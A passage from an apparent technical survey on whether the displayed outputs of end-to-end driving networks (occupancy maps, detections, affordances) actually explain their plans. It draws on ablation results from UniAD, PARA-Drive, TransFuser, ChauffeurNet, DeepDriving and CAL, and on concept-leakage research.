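Whether a network uses information can also depend on the form of its input. Those figures come from sentences in which BERT was given every word. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, and the random control lowered it to 57.5%. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that an earlier part of the model may have already used the phrase boundaries. Similarly, an early layer of a driving network could lower the target speed in response to a pedestrian, and later layers could then use only that speed.

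However, *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting only the one direction a probe found, as many studies do, proves little, because the features may hold the same quantity in other directions. Suppose the features store the gap twice, and the display reads one copy and the planner the other. Deleting the display's copy ruins the display but leaves the braking unchanged, even though the planner uses the gap. In Jiang's experiments on small sequence models, a new probe recovered the supposedly deleted quantity every time. When Jiang instead removed directions until no linear probe could recover the quantity, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy in relative terms, compared with under 3% for random directions, so quantities that had looked unused mattered a great deal. Even this method can miss information that the features encode nonlinearly.

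Correlated quantities cause the opposite error. In the toy network's training data, the gap and the recent braking determine each other exactly, so removing everything that predicts the gap also removes the recent braking. The plan would then change even in the network that uses only recent braking, and the test would wrongly indicate that this network uses the gap. As a partial check, Elazar and colleagues give the true property back to the model, retrain the later layers and see whether performance recovers. But recovery shows only that the property is enough to make up for the loss, not that the original model relied on it.

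### Blank cameras and false speeds

Li and colleagues intervened on the inputs of a driving network instead of its features. Besides the blank images and halved speed already described, they tested VAD with simulated weather in the images and several false speeds. VAD's planner receives ego status as well as features from the detection and map heads, so the wiring allows it to use both. In the table, higher is better for the detection and map scores, and lower is better for the other columns. The last column gives the rate at which plans hit the road's edge.

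| Change to the input | Detection score | Map score | L2 error (m) | Collision rate (%) | Road-edge rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 47.0 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Rain in the images | 29.1 | 13.0 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.89 |
| Blank images | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| Speed halved | 45.5 | 47.0 | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |
| Speed multiplied by 1.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 |
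| Speed set to zero | 45.5 | 47.0 | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 |

Rain cut VAD's map score by almost three quarters, while the collision rate fell slightly. False speeds ruined the plan but left the detection and map scores unchanged. Someone watching VAD's display would therefore have seen serious faults when the plans were nearly normal and no faults when they were badly wrong. This counts against both the argument from accuracy and Tampuu and colleagues' inference.

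Any competent planner should respond to the car's speed, so large errors when it is given a false speed do not by themselves show that the planner is bad.

L2 error is also a weak measure of what information a network uses, because two quite different plans can have the same error. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested another network, SparseDrive, by suppressing its internal queries for objects that, by the paper's geometric rules, could not physically affect the car. In some frames, one such object had shifted the plan as much as a relevant object did. Yet suppressing them all changed the standard open-loop measures by less than 0.1 metres. VAD's small rise in error with blank images could therefore mean that its planner ignores the cameras, or that its plans changed in ways the average does not show.

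A comparison between two separately trained networks is more persuasive. When Li and colleagues also gave their minimal camera-based planner the ego status, it had an L2 error of 0.35 metres, a collision rate of 0.34% and a road-edge rate of 3.16%. Their network without cameras scored 0.35 metres, 0.37% and 2.93%, so the cameras added almost nothing on these measures. Adding ego status also moved the strongest activity in the camera-based planner's bird's-eye-view features from the road ahead to the area right around the car, and often behind it. Li and colleagues suspect that the planner had learned almost nothing useful from the images.

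Dependence on the images can be greater in other designs. For *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues built a one-camera planner and combined each of 9,000 images with three route commands and two histories of the car's motion. They recoded the planner's final internal features into a sparser form and measured how much each input contributed to their variation. The image alone accounted for 14.3%, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18.5%. The route command and motion history accounted for the remaining share, about two thirds. These shares depend partly on which commands and histories the researchers chose, and they describe the features, not the trajectory. Gagvani and colleagues make a similar criticism of intermediate outputs such as occupancy, saying that these show what can be produced from a network's representations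 but not which features the planner uses.

### Harder scenes and road edges

The ego-status results may reflect test scenes that were too easy and standard measures that were too narrow. Li and colleagues largely agree, and some of their figures support this explanation. Their network without cameras hit the road's edge in 2.93% of cases, compared with 1.59% for UniAD with ego status. Giving VAD blank images raised its road-edge rate by half, while its L2 error rose by a much smaller proportion.

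Adding the map task to the minimal planner cut its collision rate on turns from 2.25% to 0.78%, but raised it on straight roads from 0.40% to 0.91%. Turns made up only about 13% of the evaluation scenes, so the benefit did not show in the overall average.

Later benchmarks removed easy scenes. *NAVSIM* (2024) dropped every scene in which a car that kept its speed and heading scored above 0.8 out of 1, and every scene in which the human driver scored below 0.8. This filtering lowered the constant-speed car's average score from 79% to 22% and raised the human's from 91% to 95%. On the filtered scenes, a network given only ego status scored 65.6, while networks that used cameras or other sensors, such as UniAD and TransFuser, scored 83.4 to 84.0. Ego status mattered much less to TransFuser than it had to VAD. A version of TransFuser trained without speed or acceleration, but with the route command,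 still scored 81.8.

The contrast is sharper in closed-loop tests. AD-MLP, a network that plans from the car's own motion and past path without cameras, had matched leading systems on L2 error. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that on Bench2Drive, AD-MLP had a Driving Score of 18.05 and completed no routes successfully, while the paper's own camera-based system scored 86.97 and succeeded on about 72% of routes. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) reports that AD-MLP scored 0% on emergency braking, merging, overtaking and giving way. The benchmark is limited because its routes are only about 150 metres long and are in towns that the networks may have seen in training.

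Networks may still rely on other shortcuts. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes the first version of NAVSIM as largely saturated, with the best methods scoring above 90, and notes that it does not test whether a policy relies on shortcuts in the background. The paper therefore uses the second version as its main test. *Driving on Memory* (2026) examines whether networks can instead use static information to score well on benchmarks designed to prevent the ego-status shortcut.

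Harder benchmarks show that successful planners need their sensors, but not that they use the particular objects on their displays. A planner could instead be using lane markings, brake lights or crossing stripes in the images. On NAVSIM, training TransFuser without its map loss lowered its score from 84.0 to 81.6. Training it without its detection loss, which teaches it to draw boxes around other cars, left the score at 84.0.

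## Predicted occupancy and motion as side branches and planner inputs

A planner has to avoid the places other cars will reach in two or three seconds, and detection boxes only show where those cars are now. Forecasts are closer to the decision than detections are, so they look more like reasons for it. Networks predict either maps of future occupancy or, using a motion head, a path for each road user. Two networks with equally good forecasts can connect them to the plan in different ways.

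### ChauffeurNet's occupancy maps

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes an early driving network with an occupancy head, developed at Waymo. A separate perception system first draws the scene as a set of top-down images, which the network takes as input instead of raw sensor data. The images show the road, the traffic lights, the speed limit, the route, other road users and the car's own past positions. Each image is 400 by 400 pixels at 20 centimetres per pixel, so it covers a square 80 metres across.

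A convolutional network turns these images into features that two recurrent parts share. Both parts predict one step at a time, using each prediction as input to the next. One produces the car's trajectory as ten positions 0.2 seconds apart, and the other produces ten occupancy maps for the same moments.

The recording supplies the labels, because it shows where everyone went next. For each time step $k$, the label is a map with a one at every pixel that another road user filled and a zero everywhere else. The loss averages over all $W \times H$ pixels:

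$$L_{\text{objects}} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} \mathcal{H}\big(O_k(x,y),\, O_k^{*}(x,y)\big),$$

where $O_k$ is the predicted map, $O_k^{*}$ the label and $\mathcal{H}$ the cross-entropy. If another road user did fill a pixel, a prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 costs 2.30. When the outcome is uncertain, the average loss is lowest if the prediction matches the true frequency. If pedestrians at such a kerb step out three times in ten, the best value for the road in front of them is 0.3, and a well-trained map shows a faint patch there.

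The occupancy maps are a side branch, because the part that plans the trajectory receives only the shared features and its own earlier predictions. The published timings fit this description, since the total of 160 milliseconds covers drawing the inputs, computing the features and planning, but not the 35 milliseconds for the occupancy maps. Bansal and colleagues justify the extra head as a way to learn better features.

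ChauffeurNet trains its planner with a collision loss that penalizes any overlap between the car's predicted position and the places other road users actually occupied. This loss does not use the predicted occupancy maps, which can influence the plan only by changing the shared features during training. The paper does not measure how much that helps, because its experiments add the occupancy loss together with four others.

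Simulated tests checked whether the finished network responds to the right things. The car behaved correctly in all 20 scenarios run with and without stop signs in the input images, and in all 20 run with and without other vehicles. During training, the car's past positions were hidden in half of the examples to discourage the shortcut of continuing the recent motion.

These tests show that the plan depends on the vehicles in the input, but they are not evidence that the occupancy maps explain the plan. A person watching the maps could easily think otherwise, because removing a vehicle from the input should make its patch disappear from the forecast and the car drive on. Both changes result from the change in the shared features, and neither causes the other.

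### TransFuser's four heads

ChauffeurNet does not settle how much side branches help. *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) measures their effect in a network that combines camera images with distance readings from a laser scanner (lidar). The network has four auxiliary heads, all of which describe the present scene. One predicts depth from the image features, and another uses them to label each pixel by what it shows. The other two use a top-down grid to predict a simple road map and the positions of other vehicles.

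The CARLA simulator supplies all the labels. The label for vehicle positions is a 64 by 64 grid of half-metre cells, with a soft peak at the centre of each vehicle. Other outputs give each vehicle's size and heading.

The planner gets a much coarser summary than the heads do. The network averages each grid of features over all its cells, combines the results and compresses them to 64 numbers, from which it computes the trajectory. The vehicle head uses the grid before averaging, while it still has the spatial layout, so it could draw a car in the right place even if the 64 numbers contained little information about that car.

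Chitta and colleagues retrained the network without some or all of the auxiliary losses and drove it on 36 long CARLA routes with dense traffic. The infraction score in the table starts at 1 and falls with each collision or red-light violation.

| Auxiliary losses in training | Driving Score | Route completed (%) | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.29 | 78.17 | 0.58 |
| All except depth | 56.23 | 91.80 | 0.61 |
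| All except pixel labels | 53.76 | 88.40 | 0.61 |
| All except road map | 50.96 | 89.52 | 0.58 |
| All except vehicles | 53.43 | 88.49 | 0.60 |
| All four, worst training run | 49.49 | 90.67 | 0.55 |
| All four, best training run | 56.68 | 92.28 | 0.62 |

Dropping any single loss made no difference beyond the normal variation between training runs. Dropping all four lowered the score below the worst normal run, mainly because the car completed less of its routes. The infraction score hardly changed, although a car that covers less distance also has fewer chances to hit something. The evidence is fairly noisy. One network with all four losses scored between 44.15 and 59.45 across repeats of the same test, and the result without any of the four comes from a single training run.

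If the four tasks can replace one another like this, their benefit probably comes from better features in general. That makes it hard to identify the vehicle boxes, or any other single output, as the reason the car drives well.

### UniAD's chain from tracking to planning

UniAD connects its heads in sequence, so later heads receive what earlier ones computed. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving Supplementary Material* gives the sizes and losses at each step.

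1. The backbone produces a BEV grid of 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre across and holding 256 numbers.
2. The tracking module starts with 900 object queries and keeps those that score above a threshold, following each object from frame to frame. One extra query stands for the car itself.
3. The mapping module produces queries for lanes, dividers and crossings, and also marks the drivable area.
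4. The motion module lets all these queries interact. It predicts six possible paths for each road user over the next six seconds, with a probability for each path.
5. The occupancy module combines the road users' queries with the BEV grid. It predicts five maps, for the present and the next four half-seconds.
6. The planner takes the car's own query, adds a command (left, right or forward), reads the BEV grid and outputs six positions over three seconds.

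The labels for both forecasts again come from recorded driving. The motion loss penalizes the network for giving a low probability to the path a road user took. If the tracking module gets a car's position slightly wrong, the recorded path no longer starts where the prediction starts, so the training procedure first adjusts the recorded path to one that a vehicle could drive from the predicted position. The occupancy loss combines cross-entropy with a Dice loss, which measures how well the predicted and true shapes overlap.

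Information about a pedestrian can reach the planner through either the BEV grid or the car's own query, which has interacted with the pedestrian's query in the motion module. Inside that module, the endpoint that one layer predicts determines which part of the grid the next layer reads, so the rough early forecasts can affect what the planner receives. The final forecasts, which a display would show, are only outputs of the module, so editing one would not change the planner's input.

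*Planning-Oriented Autonomous Driving* reports an average collision rate of 0.773% for a network trained only to plan. Attaching every task as a separate head raised the rate to 0.941%, so side branches did not help here. Chaining the tracking, mapping and motion modules lowered it to 0.717%, and adding occupancy lowered it further to 0.430%.

In UniAD, the occupancy loss could not improve the BEV grid because the backbone and the grid's encoder were frozen during the second stage of training, when the model learned forecasting and planning. Any benefit from the occupancy task had to come from changes to later modules or from a run-time correction that uses the occupancy maps. In ChauffeurNet, the occupancy task may have improved the features.

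In one published example, UniAD's tracker missed a fast-approaching car in one frame and a stationary car in that frame and the next, but the planner's attention weights were high at both cars. Hu and colleagues reasonably present this as a sign of robustness. It also means that the tracked boxes may not fully explain the plan, because the planner may have responded to two cars that had no box, though attention weights don't prove that it did.

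### Correcting the plan with predicted occupancy

UniAD's occupancy maps get their own route to the action after the planner has finished. The correction searches for a trajectory $\tau$ that stays close to the planner's output $\hat\tau$ but keeps away from the cells that the maps mark as occupied:

$$\tau^{*} = \arg\min_{\tau}\; \lambda_{\text{coord}}\,\lVert \tau - \hat\tau \rVert_2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{obs}} \sum_t D(\tau_t, \hat O^{t}).$$

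The second term adds up a cost for every occupied cell near the planned position $\tau_t$. For a cell at distance $r$, the cost is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

With the published settings ($\sigma = 1$, $\lambda_{\text{obs}} = 5$) and distances in metres, an occupied cell adds 1.21 to the total at one metre, 0.27 at two metres and 0.02 at three. Occupied cells more than two metres away therefore have little effect on the correction. The forecast covers only the first two seconds of the three-second plan, so there is no map for the exact times of the last two positions.

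The occupancy map explains this step. If the planner's trajectory $\hat\tau$ passes half a metre from a parked car and the corrected one passes at a metre and a half, the occupied cells account for the difference. An engineer can check this by deleting those cells and rerunning the search, without retraining. But the map explains only the correction. If $\hat\tau$ already slows down for a pedestrian, that slowing comes from the learned planner, not the occupancy map.

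Whether the correction helps is less clear. In *Planning-Oriented Autonomous Driving*, it lowered the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%, while the L2 error rose from 1.76 to 1.81 metres. But Weng and colleagues found that removing the correction reduced their average collision rate from 0.40% to 0.16% and the L2 error from 0.83 to 0.74 metres. They report that the correction often makes the trajectory zigzag when several objects are nearby, and point out that the network never trains with it.

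The two results also use different scoring methods. The earlier protocol used half-metre cells, kept the car's outline at a fixed angle even in turns and left out pedestrians. By that measure, the human drivers' trajectories "collided" in 0.38% of cases. Weng and colleagues used a finer grid, turned the outline with the car and counted pedestrians, which brought the human figure to zero. A correction that pushes the plan away from occupied half-metre cells may score well on a half-metre grid without making the driving safer. The occupancy map can therefore accurately explain why the plan changed even when the change made the plan worse.

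### PARA-Drive's tests of the wiring

In *PARA-Drive*, Weng and colleagues cut or added connections in UniAD and compared the results, which makes the paper the clearest test of what each connection contributes. They started from UniAD without the occupancy correction or the connection from mapping to motion. This version had a collision rate of 0.13% and an L2 error of 0.53 metres, averaged over three seconds of open-loop planning on nuScenes.

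Next they cut the connection from the motion module to the planner. The planner received a command and the BEV features, and every other head was a side branch. Collisions rose slightly, to 0.20%. Starting from this setup, they removed one task at a time from training, and in two cases gave the planner information from a remaining head to compensate.

| Training tasks and planner inputs | Collisions (%) | L2 error (m) | Off the road (%) | Out of lane (%) |
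|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, BEV features only | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| No mapping task | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 3.03 |
| No occupancy task | 0.64 | 0.82 | 4.19 | 4.43 |
| No motion task | 0.60 | 0.86 | 4.05 | 4.49 |
| No occupancy task, motion queries added | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| No motion task, occupancy information added | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.33 |

In the tests that led to PARA-Drive, dropping the occupancy task more than tripled the collision rate. In the versions where the planner reads only BEV features, though, it never receives an occupancy map. PARA-Drive is wired this way, and it runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD when every head except the planner is switched off.

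Both results are what we would expect for a side branch, given the gradients of a joint loss. So when a paper reports that "removing occupancy" causes collisions, readers need to know whether occupancy was removed before training or from the trained network.

Without the occupancy task, the car's plans left the road 13 times as often, even though occupancy maps show road users rather than road edges. Dropping the motion task had almost exactly the same effect. If the planner had specifically lost its ability to avoid forecast traffic, collisions should have increased the most. It seems more likely that the BEV features became worse in general.

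In a further test, Weng and colleagues withheld the BEV features and gave the planner information from one head at a time. For each head, they compared the readable output with the queries behind it.

| What the planner receives about the scene | Collisions (%) | L2 error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (command only) | 5.88 | 4.66 |
| Predicted boxes | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| Motion queries | 0.14 | 0.54 |
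| Predicted road map | 1.22 | 1.59 |
| Map queries | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Predicted occupancy maps | 1.85 | 3.26 |
| Occupancy queries | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The planner did worse with the readable output every time. With boxes as its only view of the scene, it had about seven times as many collisions as with the motion queries. Neither version had any collisions one second into the plan, but at three seconds the rate was 3.94% with boxes and 0.46% with motion queries.

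Giving the planner queries instead of boxes improves its driving but makes its actions harder to explain. Boxes, when used as the input, contain all the planner's information about the scene. Queries improve the driving because they hold information that the boxes leave out, but that information does not appear on a display. Some of it is probably about the road, since a query can pick up lanes and kerbs from the BEV grid and a list of boxes does not include them.

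More surprisingly, a planner that received only the map queries, which are meant to describe lanes, crossings and the like, had the same collision rate as one that received the whole BEV grid. The map queries may also carry information about traffic, in which case a query's name is a poor guide to what the planner uses it for. Or collisions may be easy to avoid in these recordings. AD-MLP, which has no perception at all, also had a collision rate of 0.20% on the full test set. When Weng and colleagues kept only the 686 frames with turns and lane changes, AD-MLP's rate rose to 0.94%, compared with 0.14% for PARA-Drive.

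The wiring comparisons are all open-loop, and because they use the full test set, small differences in collision rate deserve little weight. The large effects, such as the increase in off-road plans, are harder to dismiss, since even AD-MLP's plans left the road in only 1.21% of cases.

Cutting the connections did not harm the forecasts either. With the same backbone, PARA-Drive's occupancy maps overlapped with the true ones by 63.6% near the car, compared with 62.3% for UniAD's, and the two networks' motion forecasts were about equally accurate. A viewer could not tell from the quality of the display that only UniAD's maps can alter the trajectory.

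### Planning without perception labels

Work from 2026 weakens PARA-Drive's apparent finding that a planner needs occupancy and motion tasks at least in training. When Zhang and colleagues tested TransFuser without its auxiliary losses, its score fell by only one EPDMS point, and alignment with a vision model more than made up for the drop.

The choice of vision model mattered more without the auxiliary losses. With five different vision models, TransFuser scored between 88.8 and 89.3 with the losses, and between 86.4 and 89.1 without them. The perception labels mainly helped the networks with a less suitable vision model. Zhang and colleagues then trained DiffusionDrive, a planner that refines noisy trajectories into plausible ones, with the most suitable vision model and no perception labels. It scored 92.3, slightly higher than the versions trained with labels, which scored 91.3 to 91.9.

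*Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* trains the driving network with two teacher models and then discards them, so perception produces no output while the car drives. The first teacher, a segmentation model, labels each patch of the training images, and the driving network learns to suppress feature components that respond mostly to sky, vegetation and buildings. The second compresses the detected objects, the route and the driven path into a short code, and training makes the features of two scenes more alike when their codes are similar.

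The segmentation teacher raised EPDMS on all six planners tested, by 0.31 to 1.01 points. The detection teacher raised the main test planner's score from 46.3 to 47.7. These modest gains show that a network can benefit from training on object labels without outputting objects, so the labels may have influenced the driving even when no objects are displayed.

*GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed all perception labels. Its network proposes 64 trajectories and projects a three-metre-wide corridor along each one into the camera images. It then processes the image patches inside the corridor in full detail, adjusts the trajectory and scores it. The network reached 94.2 out of 100 on the first version of NAVSIM.

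GGDriver trains on NAVSIM without direct perception labels, but it still learns from penalties that depend on the positions of other cars and the edges of the road. It learns its scores from the benchmark's evaluation code, which uses this information to check each trajectory for collisions and for leaving the drivable area. The network never has to output this information itself.

The corridors partly explain each option by showing which part of the image the network read, but they don't show what information it extracted there. The location does matter, since Sun and colleagues found that planning got worse when the network read random patches instead of those along the path. Every trajectory also draws on a coarse summary of all the cameras, so it does not depend on the corridor alone.

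Closed-loop evidence for planners trained without perception labels is more mixed. GGDriver had a Driving Score of 72.18 on Bench2Drive. Zhang and colleagues tested another such planner, a reimplementation of RAP, in HUGSIM, a simulator built from real camera recordings. With aligned features, it scored 10.3, while TransFuser and DiffusionDrive, both trained with labels, scored 24.8 and 28.6. On NAVSIM's hardest scenes, RAP had scored highest of the three, with 49.2 against 31.7 for TransFuser and 35.8 for DiffusionDrive. These planners differ in much more than their use of labels, so neither ranking shows whether the labels are needed.

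### Safety checks, fault finding and displays

If occupancy and motion heads are optional for planning, developers need another reason to run them in the car, such as safety checks, fault finding or passenger displays. These uses don't require the output to explain the plan, but each has other requirements.

A safety check needs an output that is accurate, fast and, ideally, independent of the planner's mistakes. TransFuser uses a simple check when the car has not moved for 55 seconds. The software then makes the car creep forward, unless the lidar detects something in a small rectangle in front. The camera-only version has no lidar, so it uses the vehicle head and stops the creeping if a predicted box overlaps the rectangle. In that situation the box explains why the car does not move, although the vehicle head is a side branch for the rest of the drive.

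The lidar check has an advantage over the vehicle head because it doesn't depend on the network's features. A head that shares a backbone with the planner can miss the same objects. If the features contain no trace of a dark car at night, the planner may drive towards it, and a check that relies on the head may not flag the danger.

Overriding the planner can also make driving worse. Chitta and colleagues tried applying the lidar check during all driving, not just creeping. For a single TransFuser network, this raised the Driving Score from 42.51 to 49.49 on the routes used to tune the rectangle's size. On the CARLA leaderboard's secret routes, it lowered the score from 50.57 to 41.93, as the share of each route completed fell from 74% to 59%.

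Forecasts are especially useful for finding faults because the car can compare an occupancy forecast with what its sensors detect two seconds later. A developer could collect the worst errors from thousands of hours of driving without manual labeling, and use them to find scenes that the backbone handles badly. This would not show whether any of the forecast errors caused a bad plan.

Most of this evidence comes from research networks, and little can be inferred from it about cars in commercial service. ChauffeurNet did drive a real car, replacing the existing planner, but Bansal and colleagues wrote that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. Their 2018 paper does not show what Waymo's cars run today. *Planning-Oriented Autonomous Driving* lists products from Mobileye, Tesla and NVIDIA among the systems that attach several heads to a shared feature extractor,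 but that description does not specify whether the planner receives anything from the heads.

A passenger display can be accurate under any of these designs if its messages claim only what the network's connections support. A good side branch can support the message "Pedestrian detected", but its output alone cannot justify "Slowing for pedestrian".

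## Affordances as the only route to the action

In most of the networks described so far, the planner can ignore the numbers on the display. Two systems, from 2015 and 2018, prevent this by having a network estimate a short list of affordances and a hand-written controller drive the car from that list, without access to the image.

### DeepDriving's thirteen indicators

Chen and colleagues built *DeepDriving* for multi-lane roads in TORCS, an open-source racing game. They doubted that a network could learn to steer in traffic directly from images, because human drivers respond differently to almost identical scenes. Behind a slow car, one driver follows and another overtakes, so a network that imitates both gets contradictory training examples. The distance to the slow car is the same in either case, so the network learns to estimate distances, and the controller determines whether to follow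 or overtake.

| When active | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Always | Angle between the car's heading and the road |
| Car inside a lane | Distances to four lane markings (the two edges of its own lane and the outer edges of the lanes on either side); distances to the next car in the left, current and right lanes |
| Car on a lane marking | Distances to the markings on the left, in the centre and on the right; distances to the next car on each side |

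The last two groups overlap slightly, which keeps lane changes smooth. If a lane doesn't exist, its indicators take an inactive value.

The network is AlexNet, a standard image-recognition design, with a final layer that outputs the 13 numbers. A person drove in the game for 12 hours, on seven tracks with 22 kinds of traffic car, which produced 484,815 images. The game engine supplied the true values of the 13 numbers as labels. The driver sometimes left the road or hit other cars on purpose, to give the network examples of extreme situations. The labels describe only where things are, and training includes no planning loss, so the network can use these examples even though they would be very poor data for imitation.

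The controller follows fixed rules. When the car closes on another, it moves to the left lane if that lane is free, otherwise to the right lane if that is free, and otherwise slows down. It steers with

$$\text{steer} = C\left(\alpha - \frac{\Delta}{W}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the heading angle, $\Delta$ the distance from the centre line of the chosen lane, $W$ the width of the road and $C$ a coefficient that varies with driving conditions. Behind another car at distance $g$, the desired speed is

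$$v = v_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-\frac{c}{v_{\max}}g - d}\right),$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the highest allowed speed and $c$ and $d$ are constants that engineers calibrate.

### One control step with numbers

Suppose the car is in the middle lane of a road 12 metres wide, with $v_{\max} = 20$ metres per second (72 km/h) and illustrative constants $C = 2$, $c = 1$ and $d = -0.25$. Positive steering means left, a positive angle means the car points to the right of the road's direction, and a positive $\Delta$ means the car is left of the centre line. The network outputs an angle of 0.02 radians and distances of 1.4 metres to the left marking and 2.6 metres to the right. Its outputs also place one car 25 metres ahead and nearer cars in both neighbouring lanes.

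1. Neither neighbouring lane is free, so the controller stays in its lane and slows down.
2. The lane is 4 metres wide, which puts the car 0.6 metres left of the centre line. The steering command is $2(0.02 - 0.6/12) = -0.06$, a slight turn to the right.
3. The desired speed is $20(1 - e^{-1.25 + 0.25}) = 12.6$ metres per second, or about 46 km/h. If the car is doing 60, it brakes.

The controller repeats this ten times a second. An engineer can calculate by hand the effect of changing any reported value. For example, reducing the reported gap from 25 to 15 metres lowers the desired speed to 28 km/h. If the network reports a clear left lane instead, the target becomes that lane's centre line, 3.4 metres to the left, and the steering command jumps from −0.06 to 0.61.

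On test images, the network misjudged the distance to the car in its own lane by 4.7 metres on average. In this example, an error of that size would change the desired speed to about 39 or 51 km/h.

The 13 indicators don't quite account for everything the car does. The controller also uses the car's speed and its last few steering angles. Because the camera can't see behind the car, it uses a timer to determine when it is safe to change lanes after overtaking.

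Chen and colleagues report that the system drove in the game without collisions. A network they trained to steer directly from images often hit the cars ahead, but it had learned from only about 80,000 images.

### Six affordances for town driving

TORCS has no junctions, pedestrians or traffic lights. *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* describes CAL, a system for driving in towns that uses six affordances. Three are categories: whether an obstacle requires an emergency stop, whether there is a red light, and what any speed sign shows. The other three are the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car's angle to the road and its distance from the centre line. The last two depend on the navigation command, since a car turning left at a junction must follow a different line from one going straight.

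The network learned from about 240,000 images of one town in the CARLA simulator. As in *DeepDriving*, its training did not involve the controller. The controller is always in one of five states.

| State, most urgent first | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Obstacle probability above 0.7 | Full brake |
| Red light | Red-light probability above 0.9 | Brake in proportion to speed |
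| Over the limit | More than 15 km/h too fast | Brake in proportion to speed divided by the limit |
| Following | Vehicle ahead | Speed set by the gap |
| Cruising | None of the above | Drive at the limit, slower in turns |

The car continues at an obstacle probability of 0.69 and brakes fully at 0.71. No other quantity in the network can trigger an emergency stop, so the obstacle output is always the reason for one.

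The researchers compared CAL with an imitation network that maps images to controls and with a conventional modular system. The table gives the percentage of trips each system completed among moving cars and pedestrians.

| Conditions | CAL | Imitation | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, familiar weather | 83 | 83 | 77 |
| Training town, new weather | 82 | 82 | 89 |
| New town, familiar weather | 64 | 38 | 24 |
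| New town, new weather | 64 | 42 | 44 |

In the new town with familiar weather, CAL drove 26.5 km per collision with a pedestrian, compared with 1.9 km for the imitation network. It was no better at avoiding fixed objects, which it hit every 0.36 km, and it drove onto the pavement every 0.88 km. These results don't isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because CAL also analyses several video frames at once and its steering rule includes a term to reduce swaying. Using several frames instead of one cut its error in estimating the car's angle by 74%.

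CAL did worse than the imitation network on one task, driving straight ahead in the new town in familiar weather. The researchers traced the failures to one weather condition in which trees cast shadows on the road. The shadows distorted the estimated distance to the centre line, so the car sometimes drifted off the street. The list of affordances partly explains this failure. Anyone can check in the steering formula that the wrong distance made the car steer off the road, but the list doesn't show that shadows caused the error.

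Another shadow was more useful. In one scene, a heat map of the regions that influenced the obstacle output highlighted a pedestrian's shadow before the pedestrian came into view. Displaying the six affordances would not show that either output depended on a shadow. The guarantee covers the step from affordance to action, but the step from image to affordance is as opaque as in any other network.

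### The same quantities beside the command

*Learning End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Guided Auxiliary Supervision* (Mehta, Subramanian and Subramanian, 2018) describes a network trained in CARLA to predict 13 affordances much like CAL's, including the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead and the distances to pedestrians and junctions. The network also predicts eight "action primitives", such as "slow down" and "turn left". A display of its outputs could look very similar to one of CAL's.

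The network predicts the affordances from image features, uses them to reweight those same features, and computes the steering, throttle and brake from the result. The affordances are a planner input, but the image features still reach the command. If an engineer halves the reported gap to the car ahead, CAL's formula gives the new target speed, but this network's command might hardly change.

Mehta and colleagues say that the predictions help people understand the network's decisions. Their evidence is that the network matched human commands on 10,000 held-out images better than a version trained without the auxiliary losses. But both versions had the same architecture, so the comparison shows only that the labels helped the network learn. The test was also open-loop, with no driving scores.

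The action primitives explain even less. Their labels come from fixed rules that classify the human driver's steering and pedal use, so "slow down" roughly describes the command but gives no reason for it.

### Information hidden in the values

Hand-written controllers are hard to extend to every situation, and some developers replace them with learned planners. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021), for example, gives affordances and route waypoints to a policy that learns by trial and error. The affordances still determine the action, but a learned planner may also use information in them that their labels don't describe.

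Suppose a network outputs the probability that a pedestrian is in the car's lane. The output is 0.02 on an empty road and 0.06 near a crossing with nobody on it. The display shows "no pedestrian" both times, but the planner can learn to slow down at 0.06. It would then be using an output labeled as a pedestrian probability to detect crossings.

Researchers call this leakage, and they have studied it mainly in image classifiers such as the concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues. The same framework covers continuous quantities such as distances, as *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the task as

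$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat C_i$ the model's representation of it and $Y$ the final label. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A leaking concept tells the rest of the model more about the answer than the true concept would.

Joint training encourages leakage because distorting a reported value lowers the total loss whenever it reduces the planning loss by more than it raises the value's own loss.

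Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on knee x-rays, where a model has to grade arthritis from ten clinical findings. They trained models with one finding in the bottleneck. Given the true value of that finding, a model had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the finding. Jointly trained models, which had to estimate the finding from the x-ray, had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. That is almost as good as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten findings, so the single number must have carried much more information than the value of the finding.

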